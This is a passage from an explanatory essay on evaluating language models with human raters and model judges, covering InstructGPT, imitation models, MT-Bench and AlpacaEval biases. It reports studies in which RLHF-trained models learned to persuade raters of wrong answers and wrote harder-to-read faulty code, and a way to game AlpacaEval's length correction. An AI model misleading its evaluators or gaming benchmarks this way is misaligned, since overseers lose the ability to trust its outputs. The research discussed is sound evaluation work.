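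How much raters' misreadings matter depends on the size of the lead. If raters misread the request in 10% of comparisons, and the request author would have reversed all of those verdicts, customers would still have preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at least 75% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt at least 61% of the time. The same error rate could lower GPT-4.5's 57% to 47%. GPT-3's failures were also often so basic that a rater could recognize them without knowing anything about the customer. For example, when asked for a story about a frog, GPT-3 responded with three more story ideas.

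InstructGPT's evaluation is therefore strong evidence that the model had learned to do the task described in a request, but much weaker evidence that it got better at inferring what people left out. Raters were told to skip very unclear requests, which weakens the evidence about inference further because skipped requests weren't rated. Raters marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test requests, where the ability to infer intent would have been most useful.

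### Training and testing with the same workforce

OpenAI researchers had already seen what can go wrong when the people who train a model also grade it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Workers at Scale AI repeatedly chose the best of four summaries, and the model learned from their choices. Workers from the same company then judged the finished model.

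The workers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, and on news articles 98% of its sentences came straight from the source. When a program copied the first three sentences of the text, the workers preferred that to the human summaries too, and slightly preferred it to the trained model's summaries.

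Ziegler and colleagues had told workers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries themselves, they found 26 and 29 of them accurate, so the workers were rewarding summaries that really were accurate. The researchers suspected that some workers were also checking for copying because it was quick. Either way, the workers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. Another sign of this was that the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way choices, but with the workers on only 46% of those for Reddit summaries.

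Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the workforce that trained it. A high win rate shows that the trained model pleases those people, but not that their judgments capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting any quirk in those judgments.

The InstructGPT team had learned from this. They screened the raters, wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and brought in the second group. They also changed the raters' priorities between training and final evaluation, so the raters did not judge the model by exactly the same criteria they had used to train it. But new raters only help against individual raters' quirks. In the 2019 study, a new worker with the same instructions and reason to work quickly would probably have preferred the copied summaries too.

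InstructGPT tended to hedge, even on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. If raters also followed that instruction in the evaluation, they would have given credit for an answer that most people would find irritating.

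A better check for shared quirks would use judges from a different source, with instructions written by someone outside the project, or ask the customers themselves.

### How researchers run and report human evaluation now

InstructGPT's evaluation still compares well with much of what researchers publish. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. They checked each paper for 20 details a reader would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation, and counted any mention. The median paper reported seven of them. Only about half included the raters' guidelines, and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals.

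Among papers that reported these numbers, the median study had three raters and 170 samples. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. A study with 170 samples could have confirmed InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 but would be too small to confirm a lead like GPT-4.5's 57%, which takes about 200 samples.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. For 90% of the tasks, researchers described how they had recruited people, but they mentioned training them for only 19% and released guidelines for 34%. They gave less detail about evaluating models than about building datasets. Some researchers may have trained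 their raters without reporting it.

The recommendations in this literature are fairly consistent. Researchers should run a small pilot to check that the instructions are clear, and estimate the sample size they need before collecting data. They should recruit raters who resemble the eventual users, have several raters judge each item, and correct the agreement between raters for chance. The report should cover recruitment, training, pay and quality checks, and include the full instructions. Mei and colleagues fit most of this into one paragraph about their own study.

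*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) follows much of this advice. It compares interfaces that different methods generated for user queries. Three raters judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority verdict counted. The paper reports their chance-corrected agreement (0.525, moderate), their pay of $16 an hour, and their ages and education. All 428 were regular chatbot users, which makes them better stand-ins for users than a general pool of freelancers, but they were still judging responses to queries that someone else had written.

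### What to do when raters disagree

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, because of the cost. The researchers could report an overall agreement rate but could not see which requests divided people. Using several raters per comparison makes this visible, but researchers then have to decide how to handle the disagreements.

Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explain how the researchers resolved disagreements between raters. In 38% of those, the researchers took a majority vote, in 24% they averaged the ratings, and in 17% they had the raters discuss the item until they agreed. Some studies kept only the items on which every rater agreed, which makes the data look clean but can remove most of it. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about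 a quarter of the items. The items without full agreement were also harder for a model judge, so dropping them would leave an unusually easy test.

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the right way to treat disagreement among raters depends on the task. If raters are counting how often a name appears in a document, one answer is correct and disagreement is noise. If they are deciding whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience, and the spread of answers is part of the result. Tasks such as saying what a picture shows fall in between, because guidelines can define them well but still leave some cases ambiguous.

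They warn against forcing agreement on subjective questions. In their example, researchers at UCLA wrote such strict rules for classifying violence on television that the raters agreed with one another but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would have agreed with.

In their own case study, Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters that stop a workplace chatbot from answering controversial questions. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and asked 80 people, recruited to match the product's users, whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. Chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.21. They still kept the full range of answers, most of which leaned towards yes, and chose the stricter filter. Low agreement alone doesn't show that a disagreement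 is meaningful, because careless answers also lower it, so they included an attention check and removed the six people who failed it.

User intent doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The person who asked for career ideas wanted something in particular, so there is a correct answer, as there is when counting names. But raters can't look it up, so they rely on their own experience, as they do when judging sexist remarks. If two raters think the request came from someone like the nurse and one thinks it came from an app developer, a majority vote records the more popular guess.

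Researchers could learn more by having raters write down how they understood the request before comparing the responses. If raters understood it the same way but chose different responses, they disagree about quality, and a larger sample will give a better estimate of how many people prefer each response. If they understood it differently, more raters will show only which reading is most common, and the researchers would have to ask the person who wrote the request what they meant.

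## Imitation models in 2023: raters who did not check the answers

InstructGPT's raters could often spot GPT-3's failures at a glance, because GPT-3 had attempted the wrong task. By 2023 even small models usually attempted the right task, so raters had to judge whether the content was good, which takes longer. A study of cheap models trained to imitate ChatGPT raised doubts about whether raters were judging the content.

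Developers had learned that training a small open model on ChatGPT's responses produced something that resembled ChatGPT for very little money. The makers of Vicuna, one of these imitation models, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitation models.

### Close to ChatGPT, according to raters

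The researchers started from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's open model LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. For training data, they collected about 50,000 conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They varied the amount of training data, up to 150 million tokens (word fragments), to see whether more of it helped.

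Then 71 raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. Without knowing which model wrote which response, they picked the one with better overall quality or called the two equal. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers had removed prompts about coding because they doubted that crowd workers could review them reliably.

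Raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, with a sampling error of about 6 points either way. That figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. If raters called 40% of the pairs equal, each model won 30%. If they called 60% equal, ChatGPT won 30% and the imitation model won 10%. Even the second result would have been impressive for such a small model.

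Broad imitation training did not improve benchmark scores. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia, LLaMA 7B fell from 17 to 10 after imitation training and LLaMA 13B fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on academic exam questions and programming problems stayed flat or declined, however much imitation data the researchers added. A larger base model did improve scores, as did narrower imitation. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, LLaMA 7B scored 22 and LLaMA 13B scored 27.

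### What the imitation models had copied

Gudibande and colleagues compared the style of the responses with ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and a second response from ChatGPT 83%. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. The responses also became more like ChatGPT's in length and word choice.

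A rater sees all of this within seconds, but errors take longer to find, and some take training. One prompt was a question about how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for learning by trial and error. Both responses opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A rater who had never studied the subject would have needed to learn some of it to judge which was more accurate. Mechanical Turk workers earn a fixed amount per task, so taking the time to learn it would have lowered their hourly pay.

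This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. The benchmarks used different questions from the raters' prompts, so nobody knows how many errors the raters missed in the responses they compared. A model that gets worse at trivia may still write a good poem, so some of the favorable ratings behind the 70% figure may have been deserved. The raters were also right that the imitation models followed instructions far better than the base models, which is part of matching what a user wants.

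### How a confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of models' responses. They had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, marked the errors in each response. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves, about 60 for each set of hidden instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each group reported a factual error, excluding refusals.

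| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the assertive responses were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, which is the reverse of the researchers' ranking. With 60 responses per tone, the differences within the researchers' column could be chance. The cautious responses were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the columns is much more reliable. At the default tone, crowd workers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did, and at the assertive tone less than a tenth. The researchers knew what they were testing, which may have made them stricter, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference.

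Workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour. At that rate, they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error, so they can't have looked up much.

Workers also missed errors that they could have caught without looking anything up. The researchers judged that 15.2% of the default responses misrepresented information in the request, for instance by changing a detail of the article to be summarised, but workers reported this in only 5.0%. For assertive responses, the researchers' figure was 19.3% and the workers' was 2.6%. These errors are directly relevant to user intent, because someone who supplies an article wants a summary of that article.

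General impressions also affected specific judgments. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different request. Workers rated these responses lower over 97% of the time, so they were evidently reading them. However, they also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a response's claims less accurate.

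A separate group of workers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 using their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good responses sound more assured.

### Training a model on raters' approval

If raters reward a confident tone, a model trained to win their approval may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

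In the reading comprehension task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for it. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on test cases. Raters earned more for correct decisions.

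The reading model was trained against a reward model built from human judgments of either similar arguments or general chat responses. For programming, the researchers used a simple automatic check that tracked the students' verdicts fairly well. The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong answer before and after this training.

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
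| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, automatic check | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' accuracy barely changed, but raters' approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first reading experiment, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The models' arguments for wrong answers became more coherent and seemed better supported, and their faulty programs became harder to read.

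Raters put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. In three minutes, a rater could look for a few relevant lines but otherwise had to rely on the model's argument.

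Later work weakened the conclusion about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward correct answers only by luck. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended this as realistic for human evaluation, since judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

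Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used general chat preferences. With the full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened passages back and kept the other changes, the model did hardly better than guessing. They didn't repeat the part with human raters or rerun the other two experiments.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism does not undermine the raters' verdicts. Wen's raters had the passage, and they still accepted far more wrong answers once the model had learned to argue well. But most of the time the reading model could not have learned to answer correctly, so training could only make its answers more convincing. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training on approval does, although Chandna and colleagues agree that the incentive to mislead is real.

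### Do sources and model assistance help?

All three studies used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer crude errors, but recent work suggests that people still struggle to check their answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters the much narrower job of deciding whether a single sentence from Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. Raters could search the web and took about 2.4 minutes per sentence, nearly as long as Hosking's workers had for two whole responses. Even so, only 75.1% of individual verdicts matched an answer key compiled by high-quality raters. Majority votes, with five or six raters per sentence on average, matched it 80.6% of the time.

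An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Giving those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had gathered, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that they were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences.

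Raters relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Seeing only the evidence helped them when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As raters got better with practice, though, the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the fact-checker's conclusions began to lower their accuracy.

Raters also have to read the evidence. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared chatbots that search the web and preferred responses with more citations. Citations unrelated to the claim raised preference almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A model that supplies its own citations can therefore look well sourced to a rater who never opens them.

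In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out faults in code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models did alone and reported fewer false ones.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional AI explanations with "evaluative" AI help for people reporting illegal online content. Evaluative help generally sets out evidence for and against the options without recommending one. When the AI was right, people identified the relevant legal provision 86.7% of the time with conventional explanations and 82.0% with evaluative help, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell substantially, though less with evaluative help. It fell most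 when the AI's answer was nearly right. People worked faster with conventional explanations when the AI was right, so a company that pays raters by the hour may be tempted to use them.

Having two models argue opposite sides may also help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit for people.

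### Do expertise and time help?

Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often seemed to notice that something was wrong without changing their own rating.

Expertise also means different things for different requests. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts on 21 aspects of empathic replies. The two groups agreed poorly, and the crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21. Untrained readers may be easily impressed by expressions of sympathy, which is a reason for caution about the warm reply OpenAI used to advertise GPT-4.5. But the experts were applying theories of good communication,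 and the student who failed the test might have sided with the crowd. An expert on empathy can't show that the student wanted something else in the way that an expert on actor-critic methods can show that an answer is wrong.

The effect of extra time is harder to isolate. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their time limits or the skill of their raters. Hosking's team reported far more errors than the crowd workers did and presumably took longer over each response, but they also had more expertise and cared more about the result. Three minutes was too short for a 3,700-word passage, but it is unknown how much more accurate raters would be if a developer paid for fifteen minutes.

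### What a rater must be able to check

Missed errors can change which model wins. Suppose a new model makes a factual error in 30% of its responses and the old model in 15%. If raters notice an error in only one of the two responses, they choose the other. Otherwise, they choose the new model's response 60% of the time because they prefer its style. If raters notice every error, the new model wins 49% of comparisons. If they notice one error in five, roughly the rate Hosking's figures suggest for the default tone, it wins 58%.

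A rater's preference is therefore evidence that a response matches the user's intent only if the rater could have noticed the failures that would have reversed it. To judge a summary, a rater needs the original article and enough time to read it. To judge code, the rater has to run it on realistic inputs, and to judge a factual answer, the rater needs knowledge of the subject or sources that the model under test didn't choose. Even then, the rater can't check whether the response serves a purpose that the user left unstated, such as getting home from the concert in the Brighton example.

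Developers can measure whether their raters meet this standard by mixing in responses with known errors, as *EduPanel* did with ratings. The planted errors should include confident, well-written ones, since those are the ones raters miss. Developers can then report how many errors the raters caught and how often they objected to something correct. If raters catch few of the errors on some type of request, their preferences there are still evidence about tone, layout and whether the response attempted the right task. Users care about those things too, but they are a small part of what someone asking about actor-critic methods wants.

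## MT-Bench and AlpacaEval: language models as judges

Paying raters to spend fifteen minutes on every response would be expensive, especially for a developer comparing dozens of versions of a model. In 2023 researchers began using GPT-4 as the judge instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested how often a model judge agrees with people, and many later papers cite their results to justify using model judges.

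### How a model judge works

For a pairwise comparison, a model judge's prompt contains the user's request, two responses labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and instructions. Zheng and colleagues asked the judge to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better". They told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its view briefly, and finish with A, B or a tie. They also told it to ignore the order and length of the responses. These criteria only partly overlap with user intent, since creativity matters little to someone asking for a train time.

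In direct scoring, the judge sees one response and scores it out of ten. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models. For each request, comparing every pair of 100 models takes 4,950 judgments, while scoring each model's response takes 100. But direct scoring can miss small differences between two responses, and the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge.

Responses can also mislead the model judging them. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, GPT-4 correctly worked out a bookshop bill of $280 when asked directly, but as a judge it copied a response's wrong total of $295 into its own working and endorsed that response. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging cut the failures to 6 of 20. Having it solve the problem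 in a separate conversation, then pasting that solution into the judging prompt, cut them to 3. The Arena-Hard judge, one of those tested in *JudgeBench* (2024), also writes its own answer before it compares the responses.

Since judges often favour whichever response comes first, researchers usually run each comparison twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same response won both times, and called the result a tie if the verdict changed. Randomising the order and running each comparison once requires half as many judgements, and the bias balances out over a large sample.

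How ties are counted can change the reported win rate. Suppose a judge picks the new model both times on 40 of 100 requests, picks the old model both times on 25, and changes its verdict on the other 35, which are treated as ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the new model a win rate of 57.5%, and excluding ties gives 61.5%.

### What "over 80% agreement" includes

MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, maths, coding and roleplay. Each question has a follow-up. For example, a model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant. The researchers then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared them with GPT-4's verdicts. The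 table gives the results for the opening questions, and the results for the follow-ups were nearly the same.

| Verdicts counted | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters | Two random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Only those where both picked a winner | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4 reached "over 80% agreement" with people, a figure from the bottom row. That row excludes the 36% of comparisons that the rater or GPT-4 called a tie, or on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Later papers often repeat the figure without mentioning these exclusions. For example, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites it as agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks.

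With ties included, agreement is 66%, against 33% by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.49, almost exactly what Norman and colleagues reported for MT-Bench.

GPT-4 agreed with human raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge than a person. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. A judge can therefore have a higher agreement rate than the raters just by voting with the majority.

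Agreement also depended on the difference in quality between the models GPT-4 was comparing. Even with ties left out, it rose from about 70% when the models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, as GPT-4 is than LLaMA-13B. A new model and its predecessor are usually closely matched, so a developer comparing them can expect agreement nearer 70%.

The raters had not written the questions, so their agreement with GPT-4 shows that both interpret other people's requests similarly. Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on two anonymous models' responses to their own prompts. GPT-4's judgments matched 64% of those votes with ties included and 87% without. These votes are better evidence about user intent, although many of the comparisons were also between models of very different quality.

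When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the raters had missed, or they may just have been persuasive, like the responses of the models that Wen and colleagues trained to win raters' approval.

### Response order

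Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of answer order by generating two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and showing them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, was consistent on only 24% and favoured the first answer on 75%.

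This was a hard test, because even people might struggle to choose between such similar answers. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 99% of the pairs. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on maths and coding to 42% on writing and 36% on humanities questions. The order of the answers therefore mattered most on open-ended requests, which have no correct answer to check and require a judge to work out what the user wanted.

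Weaker judges' verdicts still depend on the order of the responses. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models from 2024 in *Who Judges Matters* and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the responses were shown in the opposite order. A judge that chose at random would reverse half the time, so a higher rate has to come from a systematic preference for one position. Running each comparison in both orders cancels that preference but turns every reversed verdict into a tie, so more than half of these comparisons gave no information about which response was better.

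Stronger judges are much more consistent when the order of the responses is reversed. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, kept 83% to 87% of their verdicts after the reversal, compared with 31% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. The three stronger models had almost no overall preference for either position. A developer using a judge of this quality still needs to test each pair in both orders, but will lose far fewer comparisons to inconsistent verdicts.

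### Length

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer responses regardless of their quality. Zheng and colleagues tested for it using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Length affected the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had resisted obvious padding. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 requests, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's response with its own response to the same request. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the requests as concisely as possible, then with as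 much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own normal responses was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed, so a developer could have gained several places on the leaderboard by adding one sentence to the prompt asking for more detail.

Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression, which predicts the chance that the judge prefers model m's response to the baseline b's on request x:

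$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in overall quality between the two models. The middle part depends on the difference in length between the responses z_m and z_b, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length adds little more than a large one, and φ measures how strongly length is linked to winning for that model. The last part allows for some requests being harder than others for the baseline.

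After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculated the model's chance of winning on each request, and averaged the results. The table shows an invented example with two requests. In it, the model is slightly worse than the baseline (−0.40), but each of its responses is one standard deviation longer. With φ = 1.2, the length term is 1.2 × tanh(1), or about 0.91.

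| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality term | −0.40 | −0.40 | |
| Request term | +0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Length term | +0.91 | +0.91 | |
| Chance of winning | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| Chance with the length term at zero | 52% | 29% | 41% |

The model's win rate against the baseline is 62% before correcting for response length and 41% after. The corrected figure estimates how often the model would have won if its responses had been the same length as the baseline's and otherwise just as good. The estimate doesn't involve shortening the responses and judging them again.

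With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The correction worked less well for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which still went from 18.2% when concise to 30.3% when detailed, perhaps because some of the extra detail was useful.

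To check whether the corrected scores were closer to human preferences, Dubois and colleagues compared them with Chatbot Arena's rankings. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is plausible but could be chance (p = 0.07).

The correction also created a new way to cheat. If a model's developer cuts its weak responses down to a few characters, the regression can attribute their losses to length and predict that they would otherwise have won. With GPT-4's responses shortened this way, the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% before correction. The researchers then added a penalty that limits how much the regression attributes to length, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

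### When users want the extra length

One objection to the correction is that some users want longer responses. In the Brighton example, the response that mentions the 00:16 train is longer than "23:40" because it contains what the concertgoer needed to know. The regression can't distinguish this useful information from a list repeated in different words, because it uses only the length of each response and has one length coefficient per model for all requests.

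People also tend to prefer longer responses. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, human annotators chose the longer response 60.2% of the time and the judges chose it 64.9% of the time. On overall quality, judges and annotators favoured the longer response about equally when the two were similar in length. When one was at least twice as long, the judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more than the annotators did. So part of a judge's preference for length matches human preference, and setting the length term to zero removes that part along with the excess.

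Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing responses as if they were equally long is a simplifying assumption. It makes sense for a public leaderboard, where developers have an incentive to pad responses. For a claim about user intent, reporting the win rate with and without the length correction is more informative. If a new model's lead disappears after the correction, the developer can check whether users wanted the additional material in the longer responses.

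Correcting for length doesn't fix every weakness. Researchers got a high score with a system that returned the same irrelevant text to every request. An automatic win rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model responded to what users asked, let alone what they meant.

### The judge's own text

GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline in AlpacaEval, which would be a serious problem if judges favoured their own responses. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They thought they had too little data to call this a bias.

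A judge's bias towards its own model family is difficult to measure because a strong model's responses may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same responses. Their Qwen judge preferred Qwen's responses 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the other three judges. The Yi judge preferred Yi's responses 50% of the time, compared with 42% for the other judges. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by about 8 points, although Qwen's 62% suggests a stronger bias and Yi's 50% looks neutral. The average across the four families was 6.7 points, and the effect was no smaller when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on the same responses.

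Familiarity may explain much of this. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word fragment in a text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per fragment, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, since predictable text may also differ in other ways that lead judges to favor it.

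Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own work when writing style plays no part. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then scored all the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher marks on average. After the researchers allowed for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average preference was almost zero. This fits the familiarity explanation, because the wording came from the list rather than from the models, but choosing story ingredients is very different from answering a user's request.

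Most studies of actual responses still find a preference. In nine of the twelve pairings that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, judges favoured responses from their own model family by 5 to 11 points, after allowing for the preferences of human annotators and other judges. DeShong and colleagues found no such bias when five judges scored two small models that coach dental hygiene students. But they reported a bias only when the evidence ruled out a zero effect, and no expert had graded the responses, so they could easily have missed a small bias.

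A bias of this size matters mainly when models' scores are close. Awuni and colleagues point out that 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in an AlpacaEval top ten, although they used different judges from AlpacaEval's. When Dubois and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's judge with Claude 3 Opus and then with Mistral Large, the five models they compared stayed in the same order. Claude 3 Opus also preferred GPT-4 Turbo's responses to its own. When a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, both may belong to the judge's family, in which case some of the bias should cancel out. A simple precaution is to check that the result holds with a judge from another company.

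### Displayed model names

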